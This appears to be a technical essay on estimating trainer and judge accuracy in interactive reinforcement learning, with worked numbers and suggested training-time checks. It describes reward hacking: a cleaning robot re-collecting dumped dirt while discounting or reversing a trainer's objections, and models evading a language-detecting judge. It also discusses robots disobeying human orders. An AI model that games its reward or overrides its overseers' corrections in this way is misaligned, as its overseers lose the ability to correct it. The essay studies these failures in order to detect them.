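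A trust weight can keep a poor trainer from ruining the agent, but it can't do everything that C does. C determines how many labels it takes to outweigh a given belief from experience. A trust of 0.8 in the method of Lin and colleagues only determines how often the agent follows advice, so ten consistent recommendations provide no more certainty than one. Neither this value nor Sridharan's weight can become negative, so an agent can learn to ignore a trainer who is usually wrong but can't learn from the mistakes. A designer also can't check a trust weight against a sample of labels, since no particular trust value is correct for a trainer who is right 80% of the time.

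An agent could estimate C in a continuous task by using the formula from Deep Policy Shaping the other way round. Wei and colleagues fix C and fit y. If the agent instead fixes y at its own π_R for each labelled action, it can look for the C that makes all the labels most probable together. Each "right" label contributes a factor

π_R·C + (1−π_R)·(1−C)

and each "wrong" label contributes one minus this. The logarithm of each factor is a concave function of C, so their sum has a single peak, unlike the likelihood for repeated labels on one action. For example, if π_R is 0.9 for 100 labelled actions and 74 of the labels are "right", the peak is at C = 0.8. Labels on actions with π_R = 0.5 contribute the same factor for every C and drop out, which removes the need for a separate measure of how much the agent has learned in each state.

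This calculation requires π_R to give accurate probabilities, which a DQN with Boltzmann exploration does not guarantee. It also treats the labels as independent, so several labels on nearly identical states would count for too much. None of the papers above tests this calculation.

### Error rates of automatic judges

Since 2025, several researchers have modelled the errors of automatic judges used to train language models and computer-use agents. The judge, which is a program or another model, marks each attempt as correct or incorrect, giving a reward of 1 or 0. Its errors raise the same statistical problem as a trainer's errors in Advise, although Advise treats feedback as evidence about a policy rather than as a reward.

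Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use two error rates instead of one C. The false positive rate ρ₀ is the share of incorrect answers that the judge accepts, and the false negative rate ρ₁ is the share of correct answers that it rejects. If both rates are known, this corrected reward equals the true one on average:

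(verdict − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.3, the reward is 1.5 for an accepted answer and −0.17 for a rejected one. The average reward is then 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The denominator, which *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls J, is the judge's acceptance rate for correct answers minus its acceptance rate for incorrect ones. If both error rates equal 1 − C, J equals 2C − 1, the factor by which an imperfect trainer shrinks the agreement rate.

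Cai and colleagues estimate ρ₁, the share of correct answers that are rejected, during training. A program compares each maths answer with the known solution, but it often rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. A small language model therefore rechecks a random sample of the rejected answers. Suppose the program accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and the model rechecks 60 of the rejected ones and judges 12 to be correct. That suggests 120 wrongly rejected answers among about 520 correct ones, so ρ₁ is about 23%. A moving average smooths the estimate across batches.

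The appeals don't measure ρ₀, because the estimate treats every accepted answer as correct. Cai and colleagues therefore derived a second correction that needs only ρ₁. It multiplies each update to the model by ρ₁ after an acceptance and by ρ₁ − 1 after a rejection (here 0.23 and −0.77). On average, this moves the model in the same direction as the true reward would. They report that both corrections improved learning with artificial and real errors, and that the second was more stable when errors were frequent.

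Many language models learn by a method that compares several answers to the same question and rescales their rewards to a common mean and spread. Rescaling cancels any correction that only shifts and stretches the rewards, so Cai and colleagues apply theirs after this step.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, correct both kinds of error but measure them on a separate set of tasks with known outcomes, as when a human trainer is tested before training. Their judge uses the final screenshot to determine whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. The table gives success rates for agents trained separately for each operating system.

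| Benchmark | Before training | Uncorrected verdicts | Corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

The average gain from the correction is 5.1 percentage points, although the results have no margins of error. This comparison isolates the effect of allowing for the judge's errors, unlike the comparisons of agents with and without labels. Sumyk and Kosovan caution that the error rates may change as the agent improves and reaches new screens.

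A single C also cannot show whether a judge errs more by accepting incorrect answers or by rejecting correct ones. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such judges, one language model accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on a set of maths problems. Another judge, tested on different data, accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. On an equal mix of correct and incorrect answers, the two would have similar accuracy, 75% and 79%, but an acceptance would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by 2.5 if it came from the first judge and by 30 if it came from the second.

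Even two rates may not be enough if errors depend on what the agent does. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a judge rejected every answer written in English, so its false negative rate started close to 1. The rate fell quickly once the models found ways around the rule. One learned to answer in Chinese, and another filled its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the task. An error rate measured at the start of training would soon have been badly wrong.

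## When agreement gives the wrong answer, and how to notice

An agent that estimates C from agreement checks the trainer's feedback against its own experience. If that experience favors the wrong actions, the agent will underestimate a good trainer and overestimate a poor one who makes the same mistakes it does. The estimate alone doesn't show whether this has happened, so the designer has to look for other signs.

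### An agent that is usually wrong

Suppose the agent judges only 40% of the labelled actions correctly (q = 0.4) and the trainer has C = 0.9. Both are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 6% of the time, so they agree on 42% of actions. An agent that uses 0.42 as its estimate of C will treat "right" as slight evidence against an action. An agent that corrects for its own mistakes, but believes it is right 60% of the time, does even worse, because the agreement formula then gives C = 0.1 and each "wrong" from the trainer multiplies the odds in favour of the action by 9.

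Agents can easily be this unreliable early in training. In the Pac-Man game that Yamagata and colleagues used, the agent loses 1 point per step and Q-values start at zero. Until reward from a pellet or a win reaches a state, the action the agent has tried most often there has the lowest Q-value. Suppose every state has two actions, and the agent has tried the better one more often in 60% of states. It misjudges both actions in those states and is right only in the other 40%, so q = 0.4. The Q-values may differ by only 0.05 points, but EM turns even a tiny preference into a confident estimate.

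An estimate that starts below one half and climbs as the agent's score improves is a sign that agreement is giving the wrong answer. With several trainers, the accurate ones all get low estimates at the same time. Two trainers with C = 0.9 who make independent mistakes agree with each other on 82% of the actions they both label, while each agrees with this agent on only 42%.

The remedy is for the agent to use a value of C from a sample of checked labels until its score has clearly improved, and only then start estimating C. Until then, a bad trainer has as much influence as the sample allows, and nothing reduces that influence if the sample was misleading.

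### Exploration probabilities used as beliefs

Yamagata and colleagues compute π_R with the Boltzmann formula. At their temperature of 1.5, a gap of 5 points between two Q-values (half the value of a pellet) gives odds of 28 to 1 in favor of the higher-valued action. The same gap gives the same odds whether the agent has tried each action twice or two thousand times.

The Boltzmann formula has a known weakness in that it ignores how uncertain the value estimates are. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) identifies this as a crucial shortcoming in repeated choices between options with unknown average rewards, and proposes a separate learning rate for each option that reflects the uncertainty. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) warns against reading the resulting probabilities as uncertainty about the actions. In its example, the agent is much less sure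 about one action's value in the second of two situations, but Boltzmann exploration behaves identically in both because the average values are the same. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) makes the same criticism of more recent methods.

To show how large the error can be, the table uses the visit-count method that Erskine and colleagues use to choose which actions to ask about. It applies the method to a gap of 5 points, with the base variance (the variance after one try) of 5,000 from their glucose experiment. A suitable base variance depends on the task's rewards, so the figures are only an illustration.

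| Tries of each action | Probability that the higher-valued action is better | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 17 to 1 |

The agent would need to try each action about 1,300 times to justify odds of 28 to 1. If it assumes those odds from the start, it will attribute most disagreements to trainer error.

Small rewards cause the opposite problem. Suppose the only reward in a task is 1 point for reaching the goal, so all Q-values lie between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1.5, the best of four actions has a probability of at most 0.39. Since this is below one half, even an agent that had learned the task perfectly would count praise for the best action as a mistake.

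A designer can detect both problems by storing π_R for a sample of actions and checking it later. If the agent gave a set of actions a probability of 0.9, about nine in ten of them should still be its top choices after much more experience. A quicker test is to rerun the estimator on the same labels and Q-values with the temperature doubled. If the estimate of C changes a lot, it depends on a setting chosen for exploration.

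The agent can keep the Boltzmann formula for exploring and use visit counts, or draws from Bayesian Q-learning, to judge the trainer. Erskine and colleagues don't do this. The change requires a count for every action and a tuned base variance. It also accounts only for random error in the Q-values. A value learned from wrong estimates of later states can still be wrong after thousands of visits.

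### Mistakes that the agent and trainer share

Suppose the agent misjudges 20% of the labelled actions and the trainer 30%. If their mistakes are independent, as the agreement formula assumes, they agree 62% of the time and the formula gives the correct C of 0.7. If the trainer instead shares two thirds of the agent's mistakes, they agree 77% of the time and the formula gives 0.94. Each label then multiplies the odds by 17, when it should multiply them by 2.3.

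Medical researchers meet this problem when they compare a new test with an imperfect older one. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, the new test commonly looks worse than it is when the two tests' errors are independent, and better than it is when their errors are strongly related. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the new test detects 80% of cases and the older test detects 50%. If the two tests' errors among people with the disease have a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96% of cases when judged against the older one.

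Shared mistakes can also make the agent rank trainers in the wrong order. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which estimated differences between two tests were strongly biased only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not. In the example above, a second trainer with C = 0.8 and independent mistakes would agree with the agent 68% of the time, so the agent would rank this more accurate trainer below the one with C = 0.7.

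Trainers who judge moves by how the game turned out share the agent's mistakes, but labels can also create shared mistakes by changing what the agent experiences. Suppose one route is worth 40 points and another 20, and the trainer mistakenly labels the better route "wrong" before the agent has learned anything about it. The agent takes the other route, whose Q-value rises to 20 while the better route's stays at zero. At a temperature of 1.5, π_R then favours the worse route by about 600,000 to 1. The agent computes π_R from reward alone, but it has gathered reward only on the route the label steered it towards. π_R therefore agrees with the mistaken label, which raises the estimate of C.

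Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, report a similar lock-in. Their agent had five simulated teachers, each trained with different rewards, who all guided it to the same goal in a grid. The agent consulted the teacher with the highest total reward so far. Over 1,250 runs, it chose one teacher 93% of the time, although every teacher was equally likely to give its best advice. They explain that a teacher with small step penalties gets ahead early, so the agent consults it more often and its total grows further.

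That explains the lock-in but not why this particular teacher won. The winner had a step penalty of 0.05 and a goal reward of 5, while another teacher had a smaller penalty (0.01) and a larger goal reward (10). Yet the agent consulted that teacher and two others a combined 5% of the time. A running total can evidently keep one teacher ahead for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its advice.

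A high estimate of C is a warning sign when the score has stopped improving, especially if many Q-values rest on one or two tries. To break the loop, the agent can ignore the labels in, say, one episode in ten and favour actions it has rarely tried, and the estimator can leave out actions with too few tries. This exploration lowers the score in those episodes and may be unacceptable where mistakes do damage. Neither change helps when the trainer and the agent are misled by the same lucky result. Correcting for that requires labels on actions whose right answers are known independently.

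### Labels that depend on what the agent is doing

Advise assumes that a trainer's verdict on an action doesn't depend on how the agent behaves elsewhere or behaved before. The virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues contradicts this. Volunteers read beforehand whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and they judged the same step more kindly if the dog had behaved badly until then.

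The ratings after bad behaviour differed clearly from those in the other two groups (p < 0.01 for both comparisons). The evidence that the ratings after bad behaviour were positive is weaker (p just under 0.05 on a one-sided test), so the experiment is less conclusive about whether people would have pressed "right" instead of "wrong".

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that it is sensible for a trainer to praise an imperfect action while it is an improvement and criticise it afterwards. They call this strategy "policy shaping", and point out that the algorithm of the same name doesn't support it.

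Suppose a trainer praises a second-best action 20 times while the agent performs poorly, then criticises it 10 times once the agent can do better. The net count is still +10, which at Ĉ = 0.8 favours the action over an unlabelled one by about a million to one. When the agent learns from reward that another action is better, it counts 20 of the 30 labels as mistakes and estimates C at one third, although the last ten labels were all correct. Earlier studies found that people give less feedback as training goes on, so early praise may well outnumber later criticism.

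The decay factor of 0.98 in the running average doesn't prevent this. It reduces the weight of old estimates, but the agent calculates each new estimate from the full label counts, which still include the early praise.

People's standards may also drift within minutes. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) analysed recordings of 50 people who gave continuous feedback on three visual games, for five or ten minutes per game. Clips that were similar according to an image-recognition network often had very different scores, though this was less clear in the bowling game. Ji and Chen interpret the differences as shifting standards, but their plots don't show when people gave each score, so plain inconsistency could have produced the same pattern.

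Comparing early and late labels on the same action can distinguish an inconsistent trainer from one whose standards rise. The inconsistent trainer will call the action "right" about equally often in both halves of training, while the trainer with rising standards will do so less often in the second half.

One remedy is to fade the label counts. If the agent multiplies an action's counts by 0.9 before adding each new label, six criticisms are enough to outweigh those 20 early "right" labels, compared with 21 without fading. But the counts then reflect only about ten labels per action. For a trainer with C = 0.8, the expected net count on the best action can never exceed 6.

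Ji and Chen compare each clip only with others from the same five-second window (ten samples), because they assume a person's standard hardly changes in that time. They treat differences below 5% of the feedback range as ties and train a reward model on the comparisons. With high-quality feedback, this worked better than predicting the scores directly. The method would help less with two-button feedback, because ten "right" labels in a row contain no comparison to learn from.

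MacGlashan and colleagues propose a different algorithm, COACH, which interprets feedback as an action's advantage, or how much better it is than the agent's current behaviour. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 20 and 30 points. The middle one has an advantage of +10 for an agent that always takes the worst action and −10 for an agent that always takes the best, so it makes sense for a trainer to praise it at first and criticise it once the agent has improved. One of the researchers used COACH to teach a robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. But COACH's update has no parameter for the trainer's accuracy, so a designer who adopts it loses the protection against unreliable trainers that C provides.

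### A trainer who fails only in some states

Suppose a trainer labels 95% of moves correctly in open spaces but only 30% in corners, and a fifth of the labels concern corners. The average accuracy is 0.82. With this value, the agent multiplies the odds that a corner move is good by 4.6 for each "right" label, when it should divide them by 2.3.

Cruz and colleagues describe how simulated trainers can develop this weakness. A specialised agent may score well from the usual starting state but have learned little about states its own policy doesn't normally reach. A beginner often enters such states, so a designer who chooses trainers by their own scores may choose people or programs that give poor advice where the beginner needs it.

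The designer can detect the problem by dividing states into groups and comparing agreement rates. If the agent is right about 90% of actions everywhere, it agrees with this trainer 86% of the time in open spaces and 34% in corners. A difference this large would be clear after 25 labels in corners. It could also mean that the agent itself knows little about corners, so some of the checked labels should come from there.

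Yamagata and colleagues suggest separate estimates for groups of states, but these would be less precise. With four groups of equal size, each estimate would use a quarter of the labels and have double the standard error. A compromise is to start every group from a Beta prior whose mean is the overall average. If this prior counts as 20 labels, the estimate for corners starts at 0.82 and falls to 0.5 after about 32 corner labels, assuming that the agent can score them correctly. With a stronger prior, the estimates would have less random error, but the agent would take longer to detect the weakness in corners.

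### When the reward is wrong

Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for each piece of dirt it picks up, and discovers that it can empty its bin on the floor and collect the same dirt again. A trainer with good judgement calls this "wrong" nine times out of ten. Dumping the dirt leads to the most reward, so an agent that understands its reward perfectly counts nine of those ten labels as mistakes.

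The agent is correct by the definition of C, because the labels disagree with the policy that earns the most reward. The reward is at fault because it doesn't match what people want from a cleaning robot. An agent that treats reward as the standard of correctness can't discover this, however much experience it gets.

If the trainer is right about 90% of other actions and 40% of the labels concern dumping, the overall accuracy estimate is 0.58, and the agent mostly ignores the trainer. If 60% of the labels concern dumping, the estimate is 0.42, and the agent begins to reverse the trainer's labels. Separate estimates for groups of states make this worse, because the group that contains dumping gets an estimate of 0.1, and each objection to dumping then multiplies the odds in favour of it by 9.

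An estimate of the trainer's accuracy that falls while the agent's score rises is a sign of this failure. The robot spends more time dumping dirt as it gets better at collecting points, so a growing share of the labels are objections. By contrast, an inexperienced agent's estimate of a good trainer rises as the agent learns.

Yamagata and colleagues recognise that a low estimate may indicate a problem with the reward. They recommend that the people managing the system find the cause. Managers can then instruct or replace the trainers if they are at fault, or revise the reward, states or actions to match the trainers' feedback if the setup is at fault. This is good advice, but the algorithm keeps using the estimate in the meantime, so the agent may have discounted or reversed the trainers' objections for hundreds of episodes before anybody investigates. The Pac-Man tests couldn't expose this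 danger, because the simulated trainers took their answers from a program that had learned from the same reward as the agent.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a related problem, in which a person orders a robot to take an action and the robot can obey or do something else. The person sometimes gives a bad order. Only the person knows what is valuable, so the robot infers it from past orders, then takes the action that seems best. If its model of the person is right, the optimal version of this robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, and better when the person makes mistakes.

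The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, as the cleaning robot's reward leaves out the dirt on the floor. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots missing some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards too many features.

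They also tested a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing a feature. The robot obeys the first ten orders and records how often it would have chosen the ordered action if it had seen only that order. A robot that chooses actions using the values that best fit the orders, the most common rule in their simulations, should nearly always follow a first order. If it often wouldn't, its model is probably missing a feature, and it keeps obeying. With this test, robots that lacked features did better than before, and robots with a complete model did just as well as before.

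Advise has no equivalent guarantee about first labels, so a designer can't copy the test directly, but can copy the fallback of continuing to follow the person when the agent's model of the task is in doubt. In policy shaping, this means returning to a Ĉ that comes from checked labels until somebody has examined the reward. The fallback relies on people usually giving good orders, as the simulated people did, so it would be a poor choice for a trainer whose buttons are swapped.

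### Checks to run during training

The table lists five checks that use little more than the labels and estimates the agent already has.

| Check | How to do it | What it guards against | Cost or blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out labels | Mix actions with known answers into the ones that the trainer labels | Blaming the trainer for the agent's mistakes or a faulty reward | Takes labelling time, and somebody has to supply the answers |
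| Delayed start | Use a tested value of C until the agent's score has clearly improved | Letting an ignorant agent judge the trainer | A bad trainer may keep full influence during the delay |
| Floor at 0.5 | Never let the label weight become negative | Reading a good trainer's labels backwards | Wastes the labels of a trainer who really is inverted |
| Restarts from both sides | Run the estimator from 0.8 and from 0.2 and compare | Labels that fit two opposite trainers | Doubles the computation and misses an agent that is confidently wrong |
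| Alarm at 0.5 | Freeze the label weight and alert a person when the estimate crosses one half | Faulty rewards, swapped buttons and changing standards | Needs a person to respond, and noise can set it off |

Hold-out labels are the most informative check because they don't depend on the agent's experience. If the designer flags any trainer who gets 12 or fewer of 20 labels correct, a trainer with C = 0.8 will be flagged 3% of the time and a trainer who is guessing will be flagged 87% of the time. The answers used to check the labels should come from someone who knows what the task is for. If they come from a program that learned from the same reward, they will contain the same faults.

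When the estimate crosses one half, the hold-out labels help find the cause. A trainer who does badly on them needs new instructions or a different interface. If the trainer does well, the problem is more likely to be the agent or the reward. More training should then raise the estimate if the agent was inexperienced, and lower it if the reward reinforces behaviour that the trainer is right to criticise.

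Restarts are useful when the agent has only a slight preference. With four "right" labels, one "wrong" and π_R = 0.7, EM converges to 0.80 from a start of 0.8 and to 0.24 from a start of 0.2. Results this far apart show that the estimate depends on the starting point, so the agent should wait for more evidence before using either.

The floor is the simplest protection, but it makes the agent ignore a trainer with C = 0.2, whose labels are as informative as those of a trainer with C = 0.8. For the eight trainers in the 2021 experiment, the agent would lose 29% of the information in the labels. For the four trainers in the 2025 grid games, it would lose 11%, because only one of them had a C below one half.

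A designer can recover that information by removing the floor for one trainer at a time, based on hold-out labels. If only 4 of a trainer's 20 hold-out labels are correct, the chance that the trainer is right more often than wrong is 0.4% under a uniform prior. The agent can then reverse that trainer's labels without relying on its own experience to decide who is mistaken.
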